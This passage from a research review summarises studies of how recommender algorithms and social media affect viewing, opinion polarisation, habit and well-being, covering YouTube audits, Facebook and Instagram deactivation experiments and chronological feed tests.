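The team then used the model to simulate other recommenders. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing. The index is 0.25 if four titles have 25% each, and 0.52 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each.

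| Simulated replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in viewing | Change in concentration (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| A basic version of the personalised method of about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Like the podcast experiment, this suggests that a good personal recommender spreads people over more of the catalogue than a popularity list does. But the older method was also personalised, and it concentrated viewing almost as much as the popularity list did. The Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality between titles, hardly changed in any of the simulations. All of these figures describe the whole catalogue, so they would be the same whether each viewer watched a bit of everything or only a single genre.

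There is less evidence on individual video viewers. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a one-year observational study of new users on a large short-video platform. Their viewing became more uniform over time, but more accurate personalisation did not necessarily make this worse, and users' own narrow preferences were an important factor.

### When the algorithm learns and the user stays the same

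A change in behaviour that continues after an experiment ends may be due to a change in the recommender rather than in people's preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case where this may have happened.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

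During the campaign, the campaign group used the app 2.18% more than the control group overall and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Eight weeks later, well after the boost had ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Suppose Ana's weight for celebrity videos has always been 3, but the algorithm has rarely shown her any and estimates it at 1. Her weight for sports is 2, so the algorithm shows her sports videos instead and never gets the data to correct its estimate. The campaign then puts one celebrity clip in her feed. She watches all of it, and the estimate rises toward 3. Her feed now has more videos she enjoys, and she stays up later, even though her weight for celebrity videos hasn't changed.

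The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the recommender gave the campaign group a larger share of games, anime and sports, and a smaller share of cars and books. The categories that gained most were those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, but this increase was spread over nearly all categories. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity culture, the increase would probably have been concentrated in the categories associated with celebrity videos. Time spent on live streams, which a separate part of the app handles, did not change.

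Still, the explanation isn't certain. After the campaign, the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% relative to its earlier level, while the share of game videos rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the algorithm had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. The platform also uses the time of day to rank videos, so people who stay up later for any reason may get a different mix. Among users who saw a reminder because of the campaign, night use rose by an estimated 93% that week, a surprisingly large increase for one clip of less than thirty seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the clips may have strengthened some users' attachment to the platform as a whole.

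The algorithm had less opportunity to learn about users in the podcast experiment, because Spotify chose its recommendations in advance and did not update them as people listened. On the video platform, the algorithm kept learning from each user, a feedback loop that other researchers have studied in simulations. In such a system, a follow-up survey of viewing can't show whether users' tastes changed or the algorithm got better at predicting them. To distinguish the two, the platform would have had to show both groups the same videos for a while after the campaign and compare what they chose to watch.

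## YouTube: separating the algorithm from viewers' own choices

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She reported that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, left-wing conspiracy theories after Hillary Clinton videos, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging.

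Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions of this worry. In a filter bubble, a video against gun control leads to more like it. In a rabbit hole, which is what Tufekci described, each recommendation is also more extreme than the last, and the viewer might end up watching videos that claim a school shooting never happened. Either version radicalises people only if the videos also change what they think.

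### The loop between taste and recommendations

Suppose far-right videos rise from 5% to 30% of both Ben's viewing and his recommendations over a year. YouTube's recommendations may have caused him to watch more of them, or links from an online forum may have interested him first and he chose the videos himself, which is called self-selection.

The algorithm and Ben's own choices could also both contribute. What he watches on Monday affects what YouTube recommends on Tuesday, which affects what he watches on Tuesday and may affect what he wants on Wednesday. A full log of recommendations and clicks wouldn't record his opinions or show how much each cause contributed. Even if a recommendation came before every far-right video he watched, he might have searched for those videos anyway. The same problem arises with the Spotify users whose listening broadened as they relied less on recommendations.

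Few studies observe the whole feedback loop between recommendations and users' behaviour. *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of recommenders and found more direct evidence that these systems change what people see than that they polarise opinions. Only some of the studies had direct evidence that users' behaviour affected later recommendations.

### Commenters who moved between channels

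In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for radicalisation in 72 million public comments from 349 channels. The channels belonged either to mainstream media or to one of three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

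The researchers identified people who had commented only on videos from the two milder groups and checked whether they later commented on Alt-right videos. Of the 1.25 million people identified in 2017, more than 60,000, or about 5%, had done so by the following year. They made up about 12% of the people the researchers could still track. Under 1% of commenters on mainstream media went on to comment on three or more Alt-right videos, compared with 3% to 4% of those from the milder groups.

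About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels. This is much larger than the share of the milder channels' commenters who went on to comment on Alt-right videos, because the Alt-right's audience was small.

This method shows that the same people moved in one direction over time, which a comparison of total audiences could not show, but it doesn't explain why they moved. The mainstream channels included *GQ* and *Glamour*, so their commenters may have been less interested in politics to begin with. The researchers used these channels only as a rough check. Some comments on Alt-right videos may also have been hostile.

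Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender separately by collecting more than two million recommendations that were not based on a viewer's history. Only about 0.13% of the video recommendations from Alt-lite channels pointed to Alt-right ones. YouTube's recommendations of whole channels led there more often. A simulated user who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations at random reached an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time. Recommendations could therefore lead viewers from Alt-lite to Alt-right channels, but the researchers acknowledged that they could say little about how much the recommender had caused the movement among commenters.

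### Browsing panels

In a browsing panel, people let researchers record the web pages they visit, so the researchers can see how viewers reached a video and what they read elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 browsing-panel study, led by Homa Hosseinmardi, with a large representative sample. In that study, video views often came from links on other sites, and people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to seek out similar material elsewhere.

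Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, summarized panel evidence that, on average, people did not watch more radical content as the months passed or as a session went on. This is evidence against rabbit holes being common, though a few people could have fallen into one without changing the average much.

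Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) used a browser plug-in to study YouTube viewing in a national sample. Few participants watched extremist channels, and those who did tended to be subscribers already and to score higher on a measure of hostile sexism. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of YouTube research, describes a plug-in study in which 9.2% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel.

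Panels have the advantage of tracking real viewers' habits, but they can't show what those viewers would have watched without recommendations. Subscriptions are also weaker evidence of independent taste than they seem, because viewers may have found the channels through recommendations.

### Automated accounts

Researchers can exclude viewers' own choices by using automated accounts, sometimes called sock puppets, which watch a set list of videos and record what YouTube recommends. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of these accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos that shared a political leaning, then followed 20 successive "up next" recommendations.

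To score a video's slant, the researchers looked at which well-known partisans were followed by the Twitter users who shared it. If *R* is the number of right-wing follows and *L* the number of left-wing ones, the slant is

(*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

A video whose sharers had 90 right-wing and 10 left-wing follows would score +0.8.

The homepage showed a clear filter bubble. Its first video was very right-wing for 65.5% of the accounts trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing for 58% of those trained on very left-wing videos. The slant scores showed little sign of a rabbit hole. Along the trail, the average slant of the like-minded videos went from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones.

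The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and about 36% of accounts came across at least one. Even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a one-in-three chance overall. But the list was broad, covering white nationalist and QAnon channels as well as socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, which in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data includes Joe Rogan's podcast.

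Because an automated account has no preferences, any slant in its recommendations must come from how YouTube responds to the account's viewing history. However, few people watch 100 videos with the same political leaning in a row and then follow every recommendation. Haroon and colleagues note that they had no data on what real users click or on how the videos affect opinions.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Suppose an account trained on Ben's history follows the recommendations and gets 30% far-right videos. If Ben would have chosen 50% by himself, the algorithm is pulling him toward the centre, even though the 30% could look like evidence of a slanted algorithm.

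### Bots that copy a real viewer

To make that comparison, Hosseinmardi and colleagues built "counterfactual bots" from Americans' desktop browsing records. For each of 125 viewing histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one at random from the homepage.

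The researchers scored each video by its channel's partisanship, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. They then took the average score for the bot copying the person and subtracted the average for a bot that followed recommendations. If Ben's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the recommendation-following bot's average 0.08, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.12 to Ben's own preference.

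The difference was small for people who watched centrist news. Bots that followed recommendations ended up with clearly more moderate videos than the person had watched when that person was a heavy viewer of far-right videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation.

The design also helped explain an earlier finding from panel data, that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them. The recommender could have been responding too strongly to these bursts. But the videos that real viewers watched afterward were again more partisan than the bots' videos, so the increase seems to have come from a change in the viewers' interests, not from the recommender.

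In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to a centrist user's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos, however long the earlier history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. So viewers who lose interest in far-right videos will continue to see some, but the sidebar will soon show very few.

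This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, pull viewers toward the extremes at the time of the study. It covers only the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said it had cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Bots can no longer confirm whether Tufekci was right about 2018. The bots in the study also went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days.

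A deeper problem with treating the difference as the person's own preference is that the videos Ben watched include some that YouTube recommended to him. The comparison is therefore between recommendations plus Ben's choices and recommendations alone. Suppose his homepage shows 15 videos, one of them far-right. A bot picking at random will choose it about 7% of the time, but Ben may choose it every time. His viewing is then more extreme than the bot's, and the method treats this as a result of his taste, although he might never have found the video without the homepage. Earlier years of recommendations may also have partly shaped his taste. To know how much the recommender adds, we would need to know what Ben would watch without it.

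### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to separate the effect of Amazon's recommendations from shoppers' own choices. Their data covered 23 million visits to product pages by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing history. About 30% of the visits came from clicks on recommendations. But someone looking at winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat anyway. If so, the recommendation only saved the shopper some effort, and the researchers call the click a convenience click.

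To separate these from clicks that the recommendation caused, they looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose to at least five times their usual level, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. They found more than 4,000 such cases. Steady direct visits suggest that the newcomers weren't already looking for the recommended products, so the recommendation probably caused any extra clicks.

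Suppose 100 people a day visit the gloves page, and 12 of them click on the hat. One day 1,100 people visit, direct visits to the hat don't change, and clicks on the recommendation rise from 12 to 42. The rate at which the recommendation causes clicks is

(42 − 12) ÷ (1,100 − 100) = 3%

Applying the 3% rate to the 100 visitors on a normal day gives 3 clicks. The recommendation therefore caused about 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9, or 75%, would have happened anyway. The visitor numbers are invented, but the 3% and the 75% are the paper's estimates. The 75% is an "at least" figure because the calculation generously assumes that every normal visitor could be someone who wasn't already looking for the hat.

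If this share applies to all recommendations on Amazon, they caused about 8% of page visits rather than 30%. Similarly, in a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

The estimate depends on the newcomers being similar to ordinary visitors, but they were somewhat more likely to have a strong interest in that type of product. Requiring steady direct visits also favoured products with less appealing recommendations, which would make the recommender look less influential than it is. Every visitor to a page saw the same recommendations, unlike on YouTube.

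The 75% figure therefore can't be applied to YouTube, which can also play the next video automatically, but the same reasoning holds. Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 70% of viewing on YouTube comes from recommendations, and an unknown share of that viewing would have happened without them. Even when the recommender did cause a click, and so changed what someone watched, we still don't know whether it changed what they think.

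### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues tested this directly by randomising the recommendations and measuring opinions afterwards. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three, participants answered questions about the issue, and about a week later watched five real YouTube videos on the researchers' site. The site assigned the first video, and participants chose each of the others from a list of four recommendations.

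The slanted lists had three videos from the same political side as the video just watched and one from the other side (3/1), while the balanced lists had two from each (2/2). The most liberal third of participants always started with a liberal video, and the most conservative third with a conservative one. The moderates in between started with one or the other at random.

The slanted lists raised the share of like-minded videos that viewers chose by 12 points among conservatives and 6 points among liberals. Random clicking would have raised it by about 12 points in both groups. After a liberal first video, a random click on a 3/1 list has a 75% chance of landing on a liberal video. For the next choice the chance is 62.5%, because a conservative pick would have tilted the new list toward conservative videos. The average over four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% on balanced lists.

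Participants' own leanings mattered less than the lists did, at least for conservatives. In every group, people with firm views chose like-minded videos only 4 to 5 points more often than if they had clicked at random. They may have found it hard to act on their preferences. In a separate test, people often couldn't tell from a video's thumbnail and title which side it took, particularly for liberal videos about guns.

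The researchers combined the survey answers into a scale, expressed here as running from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). The slanted lists had no detectable effect on liberals' opinions. They had a detectable effect on conservatives in only one of the three experiments, a shift of 3 points to the right. In the gun control experiment, the 95% confidence interval for conservatives, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, went no higher than 4 points. An average shift of 4 points would result if 16% of people moved one step (25 points) on every five-point question. Moderates also shifted in only one case, by 5 points to the right, after a conservative first video. Each experiment was large enough to reliably detect an effect of between 2 and 4 points.

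Both of the detectable shifts came from the sample recruited by the survey company YouGov. People in this sample were about ten years older on average than those from Mechanical Turk, and far fewer had a college degree (Liu, Baum and colleagues, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, working paper, 2023). Such viewers may be easier to persuade, but the researchers looked for differences by age and education and found none.

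The small effects are less surprising because the slanted algorithm changed the recommendation lists a lot but left people watching nearly the same mix of videos as they would have otherwise. Over four choices, a shift of 12 percentage points is about half a video, and 6 points is about a quarter of a video.

Comparing moderates by the first video they saw gives a test with a larger difference in viewing. If they clicked at random on slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video would watch about 3.5 conservative videos out of five, and those who started with a liberal one about 1.5. On balanced lists, the numbers would be 3 and 2. With slanted lists, moderates who started with a conservative video reported slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced lists, the two groups' opinions did not detectably differ. In each experiment,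 the effect of the first video was in some cases two or three times as large as the smallest algorithm effect the researchers could reliably detect. So the videos could change opinions, and the survey could detect the change. This also suggests that a slanted recommender may influence opinions by continuing the slant of the first video, even if switching from balanced to slanted lists has little effect by itself.

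The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by showing 1,032 participants a fixed series of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The series that became more extreme had no detectable extra effect on opinions, although moderates again moved modestly toward the side they were shown. The researchers also found that on YouTube itself, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

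Liu and colleagues say that their results apply to single sessions, which averaged 23 minutes, and that months or years of viewing could have effects they did not measure. In the first two experiments, they sent a follow-up survey about a week later but did not analyse it because they had found so little change straight after the videos. They also cite a month-long experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudging the algorithm toward balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. That experiment is closer to daily life, but it did not test the effect of more slanted recommendations.

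They also stress that a small, vulnerable group could be affected without changing the average much. If one person in a hundred moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, the average would shift by half a point, well below what these experiments could detect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right content dominated only 1.12% of the viewing histories they studied. At that rate, a sample of 2,500 people would contain 28 such viewers, and about 14 of them would see the slanted lists.

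## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The YouTube experiments changed people's recommendations for a single session, so we can't learn much from them about the effects of using a platform for weeks. Economists and political scientists have tested a much bigger change by paying people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often in the weeks before an election. Deactivating hides an account without deleting anything, so people can return to it later.

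### How the experiments work

Researchers first find out how much money people would want for leaving. Suppose the least Ana would accept to give up Instagram for four weeks is $60. Economists call this amount her willingness to accept. A common way to get an honest answer is to ask for her lowest price and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is $100, she leaves and gets the full $100, but if it is $40, she keeps her account and gets nothing. She has no reason to ask for $120, because that wouldn't raise the offer and could make her miss out on $100 she would have accepted.

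The researchers then take people who would leave for a given sum and pay a random portion of them to do it. Later, both groups answer the same questions about politics and well-being. Some studies also track how much people use the platform after the payments stop. The results apply only to people who would leave for the money on offer, a group that may exclude the keenest users.

The difference between the groups is the effect of the whole platform on someone whose friends still use it. That effect includes friends' posts, adverts, notifications and whatever people do with the time instead, so the algorithm's share of it is unknown. If Ana feels less hostile to the other party after a month without Facebook, the extra hostility may have come from the ranking of her feed or from her uncle's posts, which she would also have seen in a feed sorted by date. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers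 have to change it while people stay on the platform.

The effects of leaving a platform can depend a lot on what people do instead. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these experiments, tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who kept Facebook spent about 43 minutes a day on its app, and those who left put about a quarter of that time into Instagram, other social apps and news apps. Instagram users normally spent 16 minutes a day on the app, and those who left put more than half of that time into other social apps. The Instagram experiment therefore largely compares Instagram with its competitors.

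### Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large experiment of this kind in the United States. The researchers recruited 2,897 people through Facebook adverts. About three in five were willing to leave Facebook for less than $102, and the main comparison was between those in this group who were paid to leave and those who were not. The paid group stayed off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

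People who left watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. Their views on political issues became 0.10 SD less polarised, meaning the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank. They also reported slightly better well-being but knew less about recent news.

When the payments ended, most people went back to Facebook but used it less than before. Several weeks later, they were using the mobile app over a fifth less than the control group. They also asked for less money than the control group did to stay off Facebook for another four weeks.

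This is better evidence of a change in preference than most of the streaming and video studies provide, because the researchers measured demand after the treatment had ended, and partly with real money. But it isn't conclusive. If Ana expects to feel cut off without Facebook and then hardly misses it, she will ask for less money to leave it again, because she has learned what life without it is like, though her tastes may be the same as before.

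The 2020 experiment found a similar drop in later use. People who had left Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the control group between the end of the paid period and late December, almost two months later. The drop for Instagram was 15%. Meta, which owns both platforms, gave the researchers its usage records, so these results don't depend on people's memories.

### Habit and self-control

One explanation for these lasting drops is that using a platform creates a habit, and a break weakens it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

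The paper defines addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use more today than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. Someone can have either without the other. For example, a person may read the news every morning out of habit and be happy with how much they read.

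The model represents habit as a stock of past use that fades with time. In a simple version, a person's use in one three-week period, *xₜ*, and her habit stock, *sₜ*, follow two rules:

*sₜ₊₁* = *ρ*(*sₜ* + *xₜ*)

*xₜ* = *a* + *b* · *sₜ*

Here *ρ* is the fraction of the stock and of current use that carries over to the next period, *a* is how much she would use the apps with no habit, and *b* is how strongly the habit adds to her use.

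To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, this group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

The two rules produce this pattern if *ρ* is 0.29 and *b* is 1.17. Cutting use by 56 minutes lowers the next period's stock by 0.29 × 56, or about 16, which lowers use by 1.17 × 16, or about 19 minutes. One period later, the stock is lower by 0.29 × (16 + 19), or about 10, and use is lower by about 12 minutes. (With two adjustable numbers and two results to match, the fit is no evidence that the model is right.)

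Participants predicted these lasting effects quite accurately when asked, but they barely acted on them. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began, so anyone who knew that their habit would soon cost them money had a reason to start weakening it immediately. The drop in use during those weeks was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, and may have been zero.

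To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and people usually couldn't override it on the spot. The feature was optional, and 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits.

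Usage data alone can give an incomplete picture of people's preferences. If Ana spends two hours a day on Instagram but would pay to be locked out after one hour, a recommender that learns only from the time she spends there cannot detect that she wants to use it less.

Habit makes the effect of weak self-control larger than 22 minutes, because extra use today raises use later. If use stays constant, the stock in the simple model settles at 0.29 ÷ 0.71, or 0.41, times the amount of use. Habit then adds 1.17 × 0.41, or 0.48, minutes for each minute of use. Removing 22 minutes of unwanted use from *a* would eventually cut total use by 22 ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 42, minutes. The paper's full model gives 48 minutes, which is 31% of all use of these apps.

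Participants differed widely from that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42% didn't want to change it.

The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as that habits fade at a constant rate. The participants had volunteered for a study of screen time, which may attract people who worry about theirs. However, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American adults. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that a limit feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos spread across most of these platforms.

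The persistence after the bonus is solid evidence that past use affects later use. In the model, this is a change in preference, as if Ana's weight for jazz rose a little each time she played some. But people might also have turned off notifications during the bonus weeks, or taken up running and kept at it, either of which could reduce their phone use without making them like the apps any less. When someone has been away for a long time, the platform may also have less data on their recent activity to rank their feed with, much as the Chinese video platform's algorithm may have changed while its users' tastes stayed the same. The apps also included web browsers, so recommendation can't fully explain the habit.

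### Political opinions in three countries

In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the 1995 Srebrenica genocide. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) offered French voters €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election.

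The effects in the table are in standard deviations (SD), and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant. The well-being figures for 2020 come from a separate paper on the same experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, whose abstract Slashdot republished.

| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Effect of leaving on polarisation | News knowledge | Well-being |
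|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2018, Facebook | 2,897 | 4 weeks | Issues: −0.10; feelings about parties: −0.06* | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| US 2020, Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks | Issues: within ±0.04*; feelings about parties: −0.03* | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| US 2020, Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks | Issues: within ±0.04*; feelings about parties: −0.03* | No clear effect | +0.04 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina 2019, Facebook | 353 | 1 week | Regard for other ethnic groups: −0.24 (more hostile) | −0.27 | +0.18* |
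| France 2022, Facebook | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | Parties, ideologies and immigrant groups: about 0* | −0.07 | +0.05 |

In every Facebook experiment, people who left knew less about the news and felt a little better, though the improvement in Bosnia was uncertain. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation during one American election but had no clear effect on it during the next. In Bosnia, leaving made people more hostile to other ethnic groups, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

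Both American studies found a small reduction in polarized feelings about the parties, which could be due to chance. Their results differ only on issues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving one platform made less difference during the 2020 presidential campaign because political news and argument were everywhere. People who left Facebook or Instagram reported getting political information about 25 times a week instead of 26. The researchers also note that the two studies asked about different issues.

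The 2020 experiment has the stronger design. It paid the control group $25 to leave the platform for one week and the treatment group $150 to leave for six weeks. Paying both groups to leave should reduce demand effects. The large sample also meant the experiment could rule out quite small effects of the five extra weeks away on issue opinions.

The experiment couldn't rule out an effect that builds up slowly. Hostility between supporters of the two American parties has grown by about 0.02 SD a year since 1978. If the reduction of 0.03 SD in 2020 is real, a few weeks without Facebook undid about a year and a half of that growth. The importance of an effect that size could depend on whether it accumulates over years of use or appears once and stays the same.

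Leaving Facebook may also have affected votes. The researchers scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by an estimated 0.026, equivalent to 1.3% of all participants switching from Trump to Biden. But the result just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, and people's ratings of Trump hardly moved, so the effect could reasonably be due to chance.

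Leaving Facebook also seemed to reduce belief in some false claims, such as that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots, although the overall effect on telling true stories from false ones was again not significant. The clearest political effect was that people who left posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not detectably change.

Asimovic and colleagues suggest that hostility rose in Bosnia because of whom people talked to after leaving Facebook. They spent more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, friends and family mostly belong to it too, and many conversations that week would have been about the war. Facebook may have been these people's main contact with other ethnic groups. When the researchers split the sample, they found the increase in hostility only in the less ethnically mixed towns.

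This account is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results, and the split left fewer than 200 people on each side. The main result is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a trivial effect (0.03 SD) to a large one (0.45 SD). Attrition adds some doubt, because 35% of the people told to leave Facebook never joined the study or replied too late, compared with 25% of those who could stay.

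The French experiment asked how people felt about citizens with North African or other African immigrant backgrounds, and found no effect. If leaving Facebook generally hardened attitudes toward other ethnic groups, the experiment should have detected this. However, many of the French participants may not have stayed away. Partway through, just over a third of those paid to leave said they hadn't looked at their feed at all, although over 70% said they looked no more than once a day. Arceneaux and colleagues reported intention-to-treat effects, so the effect of actually leaving could be larger. In Bosnia, where the researchers checked accounts twice a day, more than 98% of those who had deactivated complied.

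Arceneaux and colleagues also combined their results with those of the earlier experiments. On average, leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.05 SD and reduced news knowledge by 0.09 SD. The average effect on polarisation was zero, but this is less informative than the other two averages because it combines an American experiment in which leaving reduced polarisation with a Bosnian one in which it increased hostility. Both results could be right if Facebook's effect depends on what it replaces, in which case an average across countries would not describe the effect in any of them.

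### Paying to stay and wishing it gone

The price someone wants for leaving a platform seems like a good measure of how much she likes it. Economists use such prices to estimate a product's total value to its users. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues cites estimates from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for individual social media platforms in the United States. By comparison, it puts the annual cost of overuse due to weak self-control at about $20 billion.

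Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that these prices can be badly misleading, because a popular product can make life worse for people who don't use it. Suppose Ana wants $50 to leave Instagram for a month. She may enjoy it that much, or she may hardly enjoy it but expect to miss every party her friends organise there. In the second case, she might leave for free if her friends left too, and might even pay $10 to make that happen. (These sums are invented.) A 2023 version of the paper compares this effect to that of luxury brands, which can lower the status of anyone who doesn't own them.

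The researchers tested this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. They asked how much students would have to be paid to leave a platform on their own, and how they would value leaving if the other students left too. By the usual measure, both platforms made students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to non-users, both platforms made students worse off. The researchers conclude that active users of a platform can prefer that it not exist.

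Students have unusually dense social networks, and few have lived as adults without these apps, so older users may feel differently. Students may also find it hard to imagine a campus without Instagram, and an experiment can't let them try living on one for a year.

Even so, the result changes how to interpret the other experiments. Someone who returns to Facebook the day the payments stop may do so out of habit, because she likes it, or because her friends are there. If she returns for her friends, even heavy use isn't evidence that the platform has made her like it more. The 2018 finding that people asked for less money to stay off Facebook after leaving it avoids part of this problem, since friends had stayed on Facebook in both groups. But being left out may have come to bother those people less. An experiment that paid whole groups of friends to leave together, as Arceneaux and colleagues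 propose, could help to separate the appeal of the platform itself from the appeal of having friends on it.

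## Switching ranked feeds on and off at X and Meta

The deactivation experiments couldn't isolate the effect of ranking, so other experiments have changed the feeds of people who stayed on the platform. A ranked feed shows posts that an algorithm has picked and ordered for the user. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the user follows.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

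The largest tests came from the partnership between Meta and outside academics that also ran the 2020 deactivation experiment. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months around the election.

Users switched to a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, on Facebook, the share of content they saw from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. If incivility and misinformation both polarise people, the last two changes could partly cancel out.

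Political knowledge, polarisation on issues and affective polarisation (hostility toward the other party compared with warmth toward one's own) did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) recruited 23,377 Facebook users for *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For a random group of these users, they lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Over the three months, such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the posts that replaced them came from politically neutral sources.

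The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

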